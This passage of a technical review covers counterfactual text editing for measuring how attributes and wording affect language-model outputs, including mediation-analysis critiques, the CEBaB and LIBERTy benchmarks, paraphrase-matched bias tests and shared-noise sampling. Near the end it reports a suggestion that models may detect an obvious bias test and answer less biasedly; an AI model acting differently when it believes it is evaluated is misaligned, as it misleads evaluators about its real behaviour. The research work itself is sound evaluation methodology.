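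Monotonicity also rules out a negative estimate, so the −0.071 for Llama-3-8B on entailment means that, for at least some questions, rewording changed the answer and the change of meaning did not. A model close to guessing will often behave this way.

Researchers can also avoid the assumption by calculating PN and PS from direct counts, because the model answers both edited versions of every question. In an invented example with 100 questions, 70 answers change only after the meaning-changing edit, 20 change after both edits, 5 change only after rewording and 5 never change. Then T is 0.90 and D is 0.25. Counting gives a PN of 70/90 = 0.78 and a PS of 70/75 = 0.93. The formulas give 0.72 and 0.87 because they subtract the 5 answers that change only after rewording from the 70 that change only after the meaning-changing edit.

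### The defence of the assumptions

In an appendix to the study, Han and colleagues defend the three standard assumptions of mediation analysis. On positivity, they concede that a new meaning always brings new wording, but reply that each meaning still has a range of possible wordings, each with some chance of occurring. That is true, but this weaker requirement doesn't cover the term they subtract in their equation, which combines the original meaning with a wording from outside its range.

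The researchers argue that consistency holds because the causal graph includes every relevant variable, so no hidden factor can influence the wording or the answer. But this argument addresses confounding, not consistency. The problem for consistency is that, as in the résumé example, many texts fit the description "original meaning, changed wording", so the result holds only for the kind of edit the researchers chose.

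The third assumption, sequential ignorability, is that neither the edit nor the wording is confounded. Han and colleagues again justify this by saying that the graph is complete and that deep and surface structure are independent. The researchers control the edits, which rules out outside confounding, but the graph leaves out whether a question can still be answered. Removing a number changes that, which could by itself change the output.

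Han and colleagues assume only that meaning and wording are independent given the question. This is compatible with their admission that the two change together, because fixing a question fixes both its meaning and its wording, so the condition holds trivially. The assumption does not help with the subtraction, which requires changing one while holding the other fixed.

### A simulation in which the impossible input exists

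Han and colleagues also tested the method on artificial data for which the true effects are known. Each example has a number d for deep structure and a number s for surface structure, both equal to a shared random number plus a little noise. A yes-or-no outcome depends on a weighted sum of d and s. The researchers trained a logistic regression model on 100,000 examples to predict this outcome. They defined the true effect of each number as the average change in the model's output when that number alone rises by one unit.

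To imitate the edits, the researchers measured the total effect by setting d to zero and adding noise to s, and the wording effect by adding the same noise to s alone. As they gave d more weight, its true and estimated effects rose, while those of s fell. The true effects never exceeded 0.25 and the estimates were on a different scale, so the researchers rescaled every curve to run from 0 to 1, after which the curves nearly coincided. Rescaling automatically matches the ends of rising curves, so the agreement is in their shape and not their size.

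More importantly, the simulation uses the same altered s in both terms. Because d and s are separate inputs, an example with the old meaning and the new wording can be built like any other. The simulation therefore supports the subtraction when the required input exists, but it does not test the substitution of a nearby text, which is necessary for real questions.

### Newer tests of meaning against wording

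*How Language Models Compress and Compare* (2026) examines how models' internal representations change when a text is edited. It compares edits that change the text's meaning with two kinds that don't, small superficial changes and fuller rewrites. In the later layers, changes of meaning altered the representations more than the superficial changes did. But the rewrites also altered them strongly, sometimes more than the changes of meaning did. The study concludes that its edits "do not isolate semantic effects". Subtracting the effect of a wording change from the effect of a meaning change could therefore give different results depending on the comparison text. Subtracting the effect of a small superficial edit would leave a positive remainder, while subtracting the effect of a full rewrite could leave zero or a negative number.

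Even the smallest possible edit can change a prompt's meaning. *Invariant Atoms* (2026) gives the example of a request to describe the hunting behaviour of domestic cats, where replacing one word, "hunting", with "sleeping" changes the subject of the request. *perturber* (2026), which describes a tool for rewording prompts, used an automated judge to decide whether edited prompts kept their meaning. Formatting changes scored 1.00, but changes to individual words scored 0.74. Masking and light rephrasing both change individual words, so some of what Han and colleagues count as an effect of wording may be an effect of meaning.

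The finding that large commercial models rely mainly on meaning also needs qualifying for newer systems. *Caliper* (2026) replaces the names of variables in causal reasoning problems with placeholders and keeps the causal graph and the probabilities the same. Accuracy fell in 39 of 40 combinations of model and benchmark, in tests that included nine frontier models from 2024 to 2026. The two results are compatible, because a model can respond mostly to meaning and still lose accuracy when the names are replaced. Placeholders also remove background knowledge that a person would use, such as that smoking harms the lungs, and it is debatable whether that knowledge is part of a problem's wording or its meaning.

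Reversing a statement avoids the unanswerable questions that masking creates. *Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance* (2026) applies six rewrites to political statements and records how the model's stance changes. Two rewrites, explicit negation and replacement with an opposite, reverse the meaning, while the other four, such as changing active to passive voice, preserve it. A model that supports "The state should cut taxes" should oppose "The state should not cut taxes" and still support "Taxes should be cut by the state". Because each edit has a predicted direction, a researcher can use the probability of agreement instead of the flip rate, and changes in probability can be subtracted exactly. Negation still adds a word, so this comparison includes some effect of wording.

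## How are counterfactual texts made and checked?

Han and colleagues could not write the text their equation required, so they used a similar one. Most counterfactual inputs have a milder version of this problem, because changing one attribute of a text usually changes something else too. Some of these side effects are mistakes, but others are consequences of the attribute, and whether an editor should include those depends on which effect the researcher wants to measure.

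### What may change along with the attribute

Age affects how many years of experience a job applicant has had time to gain. An editor who changes the age can either leave the experience alone or let it follow, as in these invented examples:

| Edit | Text | Score | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | I am 29 and have worked in marketing for four years. | 60 | |
| Age only | I am 36 and have worked in marketing for four years. | 57 | −3 |
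| Age and its consequences | I am 36 and have worked in marketing for eleven years. | 72 | +12 |

Experience is the mediator, so changing only the age gives the natural direct effect (−3), and letting experience change with age gives the total effect (+12). The difference (+15) is the total indirect effect, or the effect of seven more years of experience for a 36-year-old. An editor told to keep everything else the same therefore produces a text for estimating the direct effect, even if the researcher later calls the result "the effect of age".

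Gat, Calderon and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful Explanations of Black-Box NLP Models Using LLM-Generated Counterfactuals*, made both kinds of edit to a patient's description of a bad cough, a sore throat and a weakened sense of taste. In their causal graph, coughing can cause a sore throat, so the sore throat is a mediator. The weakened sense of taste is a confounder and has to stay the same in both edits. For the direct effect, they told GPT-4 to make the cough milder and keep the other two symptoms unchanged, and it rewrote only the part about the cough. For the total effect, they told it to make the cough milder and keep only the sense of taste unchanged, and they mentioned that a cough could affect the throat. The soreness became slight in one of the two published rewrites and hardly changed in the other.

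In a real patient, a milder cough could either affect the throat or leave it unaffected. Estimating a total effect requires rewrites that include both outcomes in the right proportions, which GPT-4 may not reproduce. Gat and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest generating several rewrites and weighting each by how likely its outcome is.

### Five ways to change a review

*CEBaB* (Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, 2022) uses a toy restaurant review as an example: "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter." The table shows five edits that make the service good or, in the last row, remove any mention of it. The word substitution is an added example, and the other texts come from the two studies.

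| Method | Result | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Word substitution | Excellent lobster and decor, but friendly waiter. | Every other word |
| Human rewriting | Excellent lobster and decor, and friendly waiter. | Other aspects of the meal, in the writer's judgement |
| Rewriting by a language model | Excellent lobster and decor, and friendly waiter. | Whatever the prompt says to keep, if the model complies |
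| Matching to an existing text | A cozy atmosphere with great pizza and service. | The labels for food, ambiance and noise |
| Altering the representation | The same sentence, with service removed from the model's internal encoding | The text, and any concepts that the training protects |

Word substitution, as in the experiments that swap names on résumés, is the simplest method. It takes little work and changes no other word of the template, which here leaves a "but" that no longer makes sense. Gat and colleagues note that keyword replacement covers a limited range of cases and is hard to transfer between languages. Removing a concept's keywords may also not remove the concept from the text. *CausaLM* (Feder, Oved and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a news article about Donald Trump, whose subject a classifier could probably still identify with his name deleted. None of the comparisons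 below includes word substitution, so they provide no error figure for it.

### Human rewriting and concept effects

Abraham and colleagues started with 2,299 reviews from the booking site OpenTable. Crowdworkers rewrote them to make one aspect (food, service, ambiance or noise) positive, negative or unmentioned while keeping everything else the same. The resulting collection has 15,089 texts. Five people labelled each aspect of each text, and five rated the whole text from one to five stars. In 99% of the edits, the majority label matched the intended one, but workers often had to change much of a review to achieve this.

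The collection makes it possible to calculate two quantities. The individual concept effect is the change in a model's output for one text:

Individual effect = f(x′) − f(x)

The average concept effect is the mean difference between f(x) and f(x′) over many pairs, where x is the original review, x′ is its counterfactual and f gives the model's probability for each star rating. In the causal graph for the reviews, no aspect influences another, so none of them is a mediator and the direct and total effects of an aspect are the same.

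The table compares the average effect of changing an aspect from negative to positive on people's ratings and on those predicted by BERT, a small language model trained on the reviews:

| Aspect | People's ratings | BERT's predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Food | +1.84 stars | +1.90 |
| Service | +0.98 | +1.42 |
| Ambiance | +0.93 | +1.27 |
| Noise | +0.72 | +0.75 |

BERT ranks the aspects as people do but gives too much weight to service and ambiance.

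The human ratings also show why averages over different edits should not be added or subtracted. On average, removing a negative comment about food raised the rating by 1.37 stars, and removing a positive one lowered it by 1.02. If both averages came from the same reviews, changing the comment from negative to positive would have raised the rating by 1.37 + 1.02 = 2.39 stars. The measured increase is 1.84 because each average comes from a different set of pairs.

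### Rewriting by a model, and matching

Human edits are expensive, so researchers want cheaper substitutes, which they test against the human edits. They calculate the individual effect once with the substitute and once with the human-written text, then measure the distance between the two results. Abraham and colleagues use three distances. Cosine distance compares only the directions of the two effects, norm difference compares only their sizes, and Euclidean (L2) distance reflects both.

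Gat and colleagues tested two substitutes. In the first, they told ChatGPT to change one aspect of a review and hold the others fixed. In the second, they searched a pool of existing reviews for one that had the new value of the aspect and resembled the original in other ways. Matching was up to 1,000 times faster because it generates no text. Their own version uses an encoder, a model that turns each text into a list of numbers so that similar texts can be found. They trained it to place a review near its correct rewrites and far from rewrites that had changed the wrong aspect. The table gives the average of the three distances over 24 kinds of change and five models:

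| Method | One text | Average of ten texts |
|---|---|---|
| Small model trained on human edits | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| ChatGPT, three examples in the prompt | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| ChatGPT, no examples | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Matching with the specially trained encoder | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| Matching on predicted labels | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| Random review with the new value | 0.66 | 0.54 |

Averaging helps because each substitute differs from the ideal text in its own way, and some of these differences cancel out. When the researchers added the human-written counterfactuals to the pool, their matching method's error fell to 0.09. The encoder could therefore select a good counterfactual, but the ordinary pool seldom contained one.

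### Altering the representation

In 2021, Feder and colleagues considered it too hard to generate a text that differed from another in a single concept, so they changed the model's internal representation of the text instead. They further trained a copy of a classifier's underlying language model, with one task that penalised it for encoding the chosen concept and others that rewarded it for keeping related concepts. In the news article, for example, the copy might stop encoding the adjectives but still encode which politicians appear. They estimated the concept's effect as the difference between the classifier's outputs with the original and altered representations.

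CausaLM can only estimate the effect of removing a concept, so it cannot estimate the effect of changing a rude waiter into a friendly one. It also compares two separately trained models, and some of the difference between them may come from the extra training. When Abraham and colleagues compared CausaLM and several other explanation methods on the restaurant reviews, matching on predicted labels did better than CausaLM on all three distances. Only one method tied with label matching when compared on direction. That method removes the concept from the original model's representation without training a new model, and the researchers suggest that staying close to the original model may matter.

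### Texts built from a causal model

A human edit reflects what the editor thinks should change. Toker and colleagues avoid relying on an editor in LIBERTy by generating both texts from their causal model. They use three datasets, with texts of 310 to 350 words on average:

| Dataset | Text | Model's task | Concepts | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workplace violence | Interview with a nurse | Predict no violence, verbal violence or physical violence | 7, such as department and seniority | 1,317 |
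| Disease detection | Post on a medical forum | Choose migraine, sinusitis or influenza | 7 symptoms | 932 |
| CV screening | Personal statement | Grade the applicant on a three-step scale | 8, such as age and education | 998 |

In the CV dataset, age influences education, socioeconomic status and work experience, and these influence volunteering, certificates or both. The published equations show how far one change can spread. Take a white woman in the youngest age group, set every noise term to its average, and move her to the oldest group:

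| Concept | Original | Only age changes | Consequences follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 24–32 | 45–55 | 45–55 |
| Education | Bachelor's | Bachelor's | Master's |
| Work experience | 2–5 years | 2–5 years | 11–25 years |
| Socioeconomic status | Medium | Medium | High |
| Volunteering | No | No | Yes |
| Certificates | No | No | Yes |
| True grade | Not recommended | Not recommended | Recommended |

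The true grade depends on education, experience, volunteering and certificates, but not on age itself, so age has no direct effect on the grade and its total effect is entirely indirect. If a screening model's output changes in the middle column, where only age changes, the model is using age in a way the equations do not justify. LIBERTy's reference texts correspond to the last column, so its reference effects are total effects. A researcher could create the middle column with the same generator by holding the other concepts fixed, then subtract one effect from the other.

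### What LIBERTy found

Toker and colleagues score each explanation method in two ways. The error is the average of the same three distances as before. Order-faithfulness takes two possible changes to the same text and checks whether the method correctly identifies which one raises the probability of each answer more. A perfect score is 1. The table shows the averages over five models and three datasets, except that the last row covers three models and only the disease dataset:

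| Method | Error | Order-faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Matching, encoder trained on the prediction task | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| Matching on probabilities of concept values | 0.44 | 0.69 |
| Matching on predicted concept values | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| Matching, general sentence encoder | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| Rewriting by Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| Erasing the concept from the representation (LEACE) | 0.65 | 0.46 |

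This reverses the result for restaurant reviews, where rewriting clearly beat matching. Toker and colleagues argue that language models did well on the reviews because they edit much as people do, and people wrote the reference texts. In LIBERTy, a rewriter would have to guess how much education changes with age in an invented world. Matching has an advantage because its candidates come from that world.

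The result also conflicts with a theorem by Gat and colleagues that approximate counterfactuals always rank average effects in the right order. The proof requires the approximations to give the same prediction, on average, as the true intervention. Gemini's rewrites evidently do not, since they ranked only 48% of concept pairs correctly in the disease dataset, 60% in CV screening and 77% in workplace violence.

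Two of the matching methods look for texts in which all the other concepts, including the mediators, are the same. They therefore estimate something closer to a direct effect, but the reference they are compared with is a total effect, so even perfect matches would have some error.

The best matching method has an advantage with one of the five models it explains, a DeBERTa trained on the prediction task, because the method's own encoder is a DeBERTa trained on the same task. Its error is 0.16 for that model and 0.48 for GPT-4o. For GPT-4o on CVs, rewriting had the lowest error of any method, at 0.43, compared with 0.50 for the best matching method.

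The study's test of different prompts doesn't establish whether telling a rewriter about mediators helps. According to the text, the best of the four prompts lists both mediators and confounders and has an error of 0.57, but the published results show a lower error, 0.54, for a prompt called "Fix All". The printed version of "Fix All" lets other concepts change where consistency requires it, despite the prompt's name, so the test also didn't compare direct with total effects.

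Toker and colleagues also measured each model's sensitivity to each concept by adding up the absolute changes in its probabilities. For age on a CV, GPT-4o's sensitivity was 0.355, compared with 0.913 for the true grade. They suggest that developers have trained such models to react less to demographic traits. But these are total effects, so a low score could also mean that the model undervalues the experience and education that come with age. In the violence dataset, GPT-4o was more sensitive to race than any other model (0.724, compared with a true effect of 0.484).

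### Checking the edited text

Researchers need to check whether the attribute changed, whatever method they use. Thirteen annotators checked samples of the LIBERTy texts and could find or infer 94.2% of the intended concept values overall, but only 84.7% in the CVs. Toker and colleagues suspect that the language model filters socially sensitive details when generating text.

Checking that a rewrite changed nothing else is harder than checking that it changed the intended aspect. Gat and colleagues trained classifiers to recognise each aspect of a review, then discarded rewrites in which the wrong aspect had changed. Without this filter, their matching method began to select faulty rewrites over valid matches. When the candidate pool included faulty rewrites, the method's L2 error was 0.77 without the filter and 0.70 with it.

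Classifiers can only check concepts that somebody has listed. In one published LIBERTy pair, an applicant's socioeconomic background changes from low to medium, but the new statement also adds that she has taken opportunities to lead teams. Leadership is not among the eight concepts, so a model that raised her score for it would appear to be responding to her background. In another dataset, Gat and colleagues had GPT-4 rewrite a tweet as if its author were a farmer. The new tweet begins with "Gosh" and moves the incident into the fields, so part of any measured effect may come from the changes in style and setting rather than the change of job.

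Fluency is the easiest requirement to meet. The LIBERTy annotators gave the texts 4.85 out of 5 for fluency and 4.79 for coherence. They also rated whether the same person could have written the counterfactual in a parallel world where only the concept was different. These ratings averaged 4.44 and were lowest for the CVs, at 4.07. In one CV text, the applicant attributes their work ethic to "my medium socioeconomic background", a grammatical phrase that few applicants would use.

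### When no plausible text exists

Sometimes every version of the required text is implausible. Suppose a 50-year-old applicant has 25 years of experience, and a researcher wants to measure the direct effect of changing his age to 29. The text must describe a 29-year-old who has worked for 25 years. A low score might then reflect the apparent error or lie more than his age. Direct effects are especially prone to this problem because they require changing the attribute while holding the mediator fixed. The total effect avoids it because experience falls along with age.

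Equations can still produce implausible combinations of concept values. LIBERTy's equation for work experience adds random noise to the effects of age and education, so it can give 11 to 25 years of experience to someone aged 24 to 32. In matching, the problem is that there may be no text with the right combination. When this happens, Toker and colleagues let one of their methods accept a candidate with a single mismatched concept.

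In *LLM Explainability with Counterfactual Chains and Causal Graphs*, Nussbaum-Hoffer, Calderon and colleagues (2026) wanted texts with many combinations of concepts, so that they could infer how a model's concepts influence each other and its prediction. Starting from a real text, they had the model change one concept at a time. Their procedure included rejecting rewrites, and each accepted rewrite became the starting point for the next. In their example, "I feel a strong headache that gets worse in the light" becomes "I feel a strong headache since this morning", which removes the sensitivity to light.

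A rewrite passes only if the target concept has changed in the intended direction and no more than one or two other concepts have changed. If it fails, the model receives an explanation and tries again, up to five times. If every retry fails, the procedure moves on without a text for that concept. The repeated attempts help distinguish a badly written edit from a combination of concepts that natural language can hardly express.

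These tests are too loose for separating direct from total effects. The researchers allow some drift because concepts can be causally related, but they do not check whether the changed concept is a consequence of the target. The models used only four or five concepts for disease diagnosis, so a text could pass even if half of the other concepts had changed. Some mediators might then stay fixed while others change with the target, which matches neither the direct nor the total effect. The same model also writes the edits, labels the concepts and judges the result. Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues warn that its errors can carry over between stages, and recommend human audits or checks by several models.

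Rejecting implausible texts also changes whom the average direct effect describes. If the 50-year-olds with long careers drop out, it covers only people whose experience would be believable at either age. A researcher can report how many pairs were rejected and whom they described, or make a smaller change in age, such as from 50 to 45. Another option is to give both versions the same believable history, such as five years of experience at 29 and at 50. This measures a controlled direct effect, which is unsuitable for subtracting from the total effect to find the indirect effect.

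## How much of a measured effect comes from rewording alone?

An edit can change a model's answer even if the attribute the researcher meant to change has no influence. Yang and colleagues showed this with 919 diagnosis questions from MedQA, a collection of medical exam questions about individual patients. They left out questions in which gender matters medically and swapped every gendered term in the rest. The swap changed 14.9% of the answers from a version of DeepSeek-R1 with 8 billion parameters, but rewording one randomly chosen sentence without changing gender changed 14.1%. The difference is not statistically significant, so the 14.9% is not by itself evidence of gender bias. For a version with 70 billion parameters, the rates were 7.4% and 6.0%, a small but significant difference.

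### One attribute, many wordings

Yang and colleagues trace the problem to a failure of treatment variation irrelevance, the assumption that all versions of a treatment have the same effect. Epidemiologists also need this assumption, which *Extending the sufficient component cause model* describes as the requirement that an exposure has the same effect on a person however they came to be exposed. Without it, one person can have several potential outcomes under what the researcher counts as a single treatment.

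An editor can change a patient's stated sex from male to female in several ways, such as changing "28M" to "28F" or replacing the pronouns, and the model may react differently to each, just as it may react differently to different names on a résumé.

*Causal inference under multiple versions of treatment* (VanderWeele and Hernan, 2011) extended the potential-outcomes framework to cases where the assumption that a treatment has only one version fails. Researchers can define the treatment more narrowly, show that its effect is stable across versions, or estimate an average effect over versions. Yang and colleagues estimate the average and compare it with the effect of harmless rewording.

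### The matched paraphrase

The procedure has five steps:

1. Edit each text to change the attribute, and record the share of tokens that changed.
2. Have another language model (GPT-5.2) paraphrase the original text, changing the same share of tokens to within half a percentage point.
3. Run the model under test on the original, the edited text and the paraphrase.
4. Measure how far the output for each new text is from the output for the original.
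5. Test whether the edit moves the output further than the paraphrase does.

Matching the amount of rewording matters because heavier paraphrases change more answers. When Yang and colleagues paraphrased 5% of the tokens in a set of patient descriptions, Llama 3.1 8B changed 6% of its answers to one question. When they paraphrased 60%, it changed 14%. Without matching, we would underestimate the effect of a one-word gender swap if we compared it with a heavy paraphrase, and overestimate the effect of a heavy stylistic rewrite if we compared it with a light one.

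For the Jensen–Shannon and KL divergences, each text has two distances, one for the edit and one for the paraphrase. Yang and colleagues use a paired t-test to check whether the edit distance is larger on average. A flip rate is a single number for the whole dataset, so they test it with a bootstrap. They resample the texts 1,000 times, keeping each edit with its paraphrase, and count how often the flip rate for edits is no longer higher than the flip rate for paraphrases. They use the same bootstrap for mutual information and the phi coefficient, which measure agreement between the old and new answers.

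This comparison is like subtracting a surface effect from a total effect. On MedQA, the total effect of the gender swap is 14.9% and the surface effect is 14.1%, which leaves 0.8 percentage points. The paraphrase again substitutes for a text that nobody can write, one with the new pronouns but the old gender. It shows how the model reacts to an edit of that size, but not to the new pronouns themselves.

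With flip rates of 14.9% and 14.1%, the model could answer the swapped and paraphrased texts differently on anywhere from 0.8% to 29.0% of questions, because the rates don't show whether the two edits change the answers for the same patients. The test therefore establishes only whether a gender swap changes the model's answers more often than a similar amount of rewording does.

### Earlier findings against the new baseline

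Yang and colleagues applied the method to several datasets that other researchers had built to study bias:

| Dataset | Models | Change | Result with the matched paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedPerturb | Llama 3.1 8B and 70B | Patient's gender or writing style | 5 of 120 tests significant |
| DiscrimEval | Llama 3.1 8B and 70B | Gender, race or age in a decision | 0 of 14 contrasts significant |
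| Q-Pain | GPT-2 Large | Race and gender of a patient in pain | 5 of 28 contrasts significant, but so was the paraphrase for 4 of them |
| Bias in Bios | Qwen3 8B and 32B | Gender in a biography | Shift of about −0.5 in the log-odds of "professor" |

MedPerturb reported that changes of gender and style influence language models more than they influence medical experts. The reanalysis used 100 patient descriptions and three yes-or-no questions, such as whether the patient should visit a clinic. The 120 tests apply five measures to each of only 24 combinations of edit, question and model. All five significant results come from two of these combinations, in which exclamations and words such as "really" affected the smaller model. No gender edit had a significant effect on either model.

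Even the positive result may be somewhat inflated. Stylistic edits often rewrote more than half of the text, and GPT-5.2 struggled to paraphrase that heavily without exceeding the target amount of change. Among edits that changed more than 20% of the tokens, only 22% of paraphrases matched the target, and the rest changed too little. Yang and colleagues doubt that this explains the result, because half of the paraphrases for the expressive style reached at least 97% of their target. For the gender edits, 98% of paraphrases matched.

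The null result on DiscrimEval is harder to interpret. Its 70 scenarios ask for a yes-or-no decision about a person, and the researchers compared a 60-year-old white man with 14 other profiles. In the larger model, making the person Black raised the log-odds of "yes" by 1.00 on average. This shift is not small, but it was not significant because the tests compared only the size of each change, not its direction, with the change from a paraphrase. Suppose a new profile raised the log-odds by 1 in every scenario, while a paraphrase raised it by 1 in half of them and lowered it by 1 in the others. The changes would be equal in size, but only the new profile would consistently favour a "yes". Yang and colleagues did not use a directional test here because each profile is a separate category with no natural opposite.

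A directional test would need the paraphrases too, because harmless edits can evidently shift a model's output in a consistent direction. In Q-Pain, GPT-2 Large refused pain treatment to Asian men more often than to several other groups. But paraphrasing also shifted the average probability of refusal significantly in 18 of the 28 comparisons, and adding the sentence "This patient record has been reviewed." shifted it for all eight groups.

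### A small effect with a clear direction

Bias in Bios has a natural direction. Yang and colleagues gave the models 4,472 biographies of professors and nurses and asked for each person's profession. They measured the log-odds of "professor" against "nurse" and fitted the equation

Δ = β × d + error

where Δ is the log-odds for the gender-swapped biography minus the log-odds for its paraphrase, and d is +1 for a swap to female and −1 for a swap to male. The original biography's score cancels, so this is a total effect minus a surface effect in a measure that subtracts exactly. With this coding, β is simply the average of d × Δ. Since equally many biographies go in each direction, any general push from the paraphrases cancels as well.

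The estimate of β was −0.52 for the 8-billion-parameter model and −0.49 for the larger one. A shift of −0.5 in log-odds would lower a probability of 50% to 38%. But the log-odds had a standard deviation of about 15 to 20, so most of the biographies had probabilities far from 50%. The gender swap therefore changed the larger model's answers only 0.7 percentage points more often than the paraphrase did. On a separate set of 1,724 biographies, the smaller model's excess flip rate was no longer significant, but its β was still −0.55.

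An invented example shows why measuring the direction of a shift helps so much. Suppose that any rewording shifts the log-odds at random with a standard deviation of 1, and a gender swap adds a constant 0.3. With 400 texts, the average signed difference between swap and paraphrase is about four standard errors from zero, which is easy to detect. The average squared shift rises by only 0.09, less than one standard error. Comparing only the sizes of shifts can therefore miss a consistent bias.

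### Can the tests detect an effect?

A method that mostly gives null results should be tested on a case where an effect is expected. As a positive control, Yang and colleagues swapped the patient's gender and asked, "Is this patient male?" The two Llama models changed 87% and 96% of their answers, and all five measures were significant. As a negative control, they asked the same question after making the patient one year older. Only the smaller model's KL divergence was significant, and only barely (p = 0.046).

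The positive control is a very large effect, so we can learn little from it about subtle ones. To study those, the researchers took the models' real log-odds on the MedPerturb questions and added random shifts to represent general sensitivity to rewording. They then added a shift of known size to represent the attribute, and repeated this 1,000 times for each setting. For moderate effects, the two divergences usually detected the added shift, while flip rates, mutual information and phi often detected it in little more than the 5% of runs expected by chance.

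The answers were also very unbalanced. The smaller model answered "yes" to one question for 99 of the 100 patients, and on that question mutual information and phi detected nothing at any effect size. When the added shift was zero, the tests gave false positives 4.3% of the time, close to the intended 5%. Because the older measures have low power, a study that measures a flip rate on 100 texts could easily miss a real effect.

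### Why a null result is not a clean bill of health

Some paraphrases fail to preserve the original meaning. One patient in MedPerturb writes that their arms sometimes ache after sneezing and asks, "Should I be worried?!" The longest published paraphrase of this message adds that the pain is more of an ache than a sharp stab and asks whether the problem is urgent. Both additions could reasonably affect a triage decision.

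Such changes make the paraphrase baseline too high, so an attribute needs a larger effect to count as significant. Yang and colleagues therefore call their test conservative and interpret a null result as "indistinguishable from paraphrasing", not as the absence of bias. Their strongest measures also require the model's token probabilities, which some companies do not provide and which are of little use for long, open-ended answers.

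### Rewording and random sampling

A model that picks its words at random can also change its answer when the text stays the same. To measure this separately, Yang and colleagues drew ten answers to each MedPerturb prompt. In 14 of the 24 combinations of edit, question and model, the edit changed the answers more than repeated sampling did. But in 12 of those 14, the edit's effect was not significant when compared with the paraphrase. The two tests use different statistics, so the choice of baseline may not explain the whole difference between their results, but controlling only for randomness would clearly have produced many more apparent effects.

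Researchers can remove much of the sampling noise by using the same random draws for both texts. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation from Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete et al., 2024) and *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (Chatzi, Corvelo Benz et al., 2024) do this with the Gumbel-max trick. For every possible next token, the sampler draws a random number from the Gumbel distribution and adds it to the logarithm of the token's probability. It then picks the token with the highest sum, which selects each token with exactly the probability the model gave it.

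All the randomness is now in the added numbers, so a researcher can save them and reuse them after editing the text. Chatzi and colleagues give an example in which an edit raises the probability of token A from 0.6 to 0.7. With invented noise values, the calculation is:

| Token | Noise | Original: log-probability + noise | Edited: log-probability + noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | −0.51 + 0.30 = −0.21 | −0.36 + 0.30 = −0.06 |
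| B | 0.50 | −0.92 + 0.50 = −0.42 | −1.20 + 0.50 = −0.70 |

The sampler picks A both times. This always happens if it picked A originally and the edit made A relatively more likely, a property called counterfactual stability. Across many draws, the two texts get different tokens 10% of the time with shared noise and 46% of the time with separate noise. In both cases, the rate at which the model picks A changes by 10 percentage points on average. How the researcher pairs the random draws therefore affects the flip rate but not the signed difference.

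Sharing the draws also reduces the variance of the signed difference, in this example from 0.45 to 0.09, so a researcher needs a fifth as many samples for the same precision. Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, proved that the variance falls whenever the two scores are positively correlated under shared noise. They compared different models on the same prompts and needed up to 75% fewer samples.

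Reusing a random seed is not always enough to keep the noise the same, because an edit can change the number of tokens and so change which random draw each later token gets. Chatzi and colleagues save the state of the random number generator for each token. *Gumbel Machine* (2026) records the noise while a model writes a piece of student work, then replays it with a prompt that asks for a different score. When the noise was not saved, a method from Ravfogel and colleagues can draw noise values that are consistent with the existing text. They caution that other sampling methods with the same probabilities would give different counterfactual texts, so the result for a single text depends partly on the choice of sampling method.

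Chatzi and colleagues used shared noise to estimate both a total and a direct effect. They had Llama 3 8B invent census records for 114 people, with attributes in a fixed order that put sex near the beginning and income near the end. To estimate the total effect of sex on income, they changed the sex and let the model regenerate everything after it. To estimate the direct effect, they changed the sex but kept all the other attributes that came before income. Most incomes stayed the same or moved in men's favour, and the total effect varied more from person to person than the direct effect. The original records had the same median income for men and women, so comparing the medians would have missed both effects.

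A model's output can still depend on wording when the original and replayed runs share the same noise. When the researchers renamed the heroine of a story from Captain Lyra to Captain Maeve, the replayed story began the same way but ended with a reunion instead of a loss. The new name had changed the model's probabilities, and only a comparison with other harmless edits could show whether its effect was larger than most.

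### Different signs of the same group

A paraphrase baseline tests one way of expressing an attribute, but other ways may give different results. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) sent three models 14.8 million requests for medical, salary and legal advice. They indicated the user's race through a first name, an explicit label, earlier conversations or African American Vernacular English. The first three could also indicate gender.

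For each cue, they compared the answers with those to the same request without a cue. The type of cue affected the answers more than the group it indicated. When the type of cue was the same, the changes in the answers for Black and White users had an average correlation of about 0.98. The correlation was only about 0.66 between different types of cue for users of the same race.

The estimated bias could change direction depending on the cue. In eight of the nine combinations of model and task, at least one cue indicated an advantage for Black users and another an advantage for White users, and the 95% confidence intervals of the two estimates did not overlap. The count for gender was also eight of nine. A single cue disagreed with the majority of cues about the direction in 32.4% of cases for race and 22.6% for gender. The majority is not necessarily right, and many of the gaps were close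 to zero, but a single cue is a weak basis for a general conclusion about bias.

Part of the reason is that the models often did not recognise the group. When asked to guess the user's race, Llama 3.1 8B identified Black users 99.4% of the time from an explicit label, 14.5% from dialect and at most 11.2% from names. The cues also changed the text's reading level, which predicted the answers in all nine combinations. OLMo2 7B never identified a user as Black from dialect, yet it had the largest dialect gaps of the three models. It may encode more about race than its guesses show, but the result suggests that wording can produce a racial gap even when the model does not infer the user's race.

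### Different ways of asking

The format of a test can also change the measured effect. *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) gave 14 models written requests for financial help, with names that suggested the applicants' race and gender. When the models rated one request at a time on a five-point scale, Black applicants scored 0.09 points higher than White ones. When they ranked several requests together, Asian applicants came 0.067 positions lower than White ones, and Black applicants did about the same.

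Lukk also had the models divide $10,000 among the applicants. When the requests differed only in the names, most models split the money equally, and the average racial gap was $36. When the stories also differed, which disguised the test, the average gap was $121. Lukk suggests that the models may detect an obvious bias test and give less biased answers, though equal shares are also the right answer when only the names differ. The gaps are averages of absolute values, so random variation between the stories could account for some of the increase.

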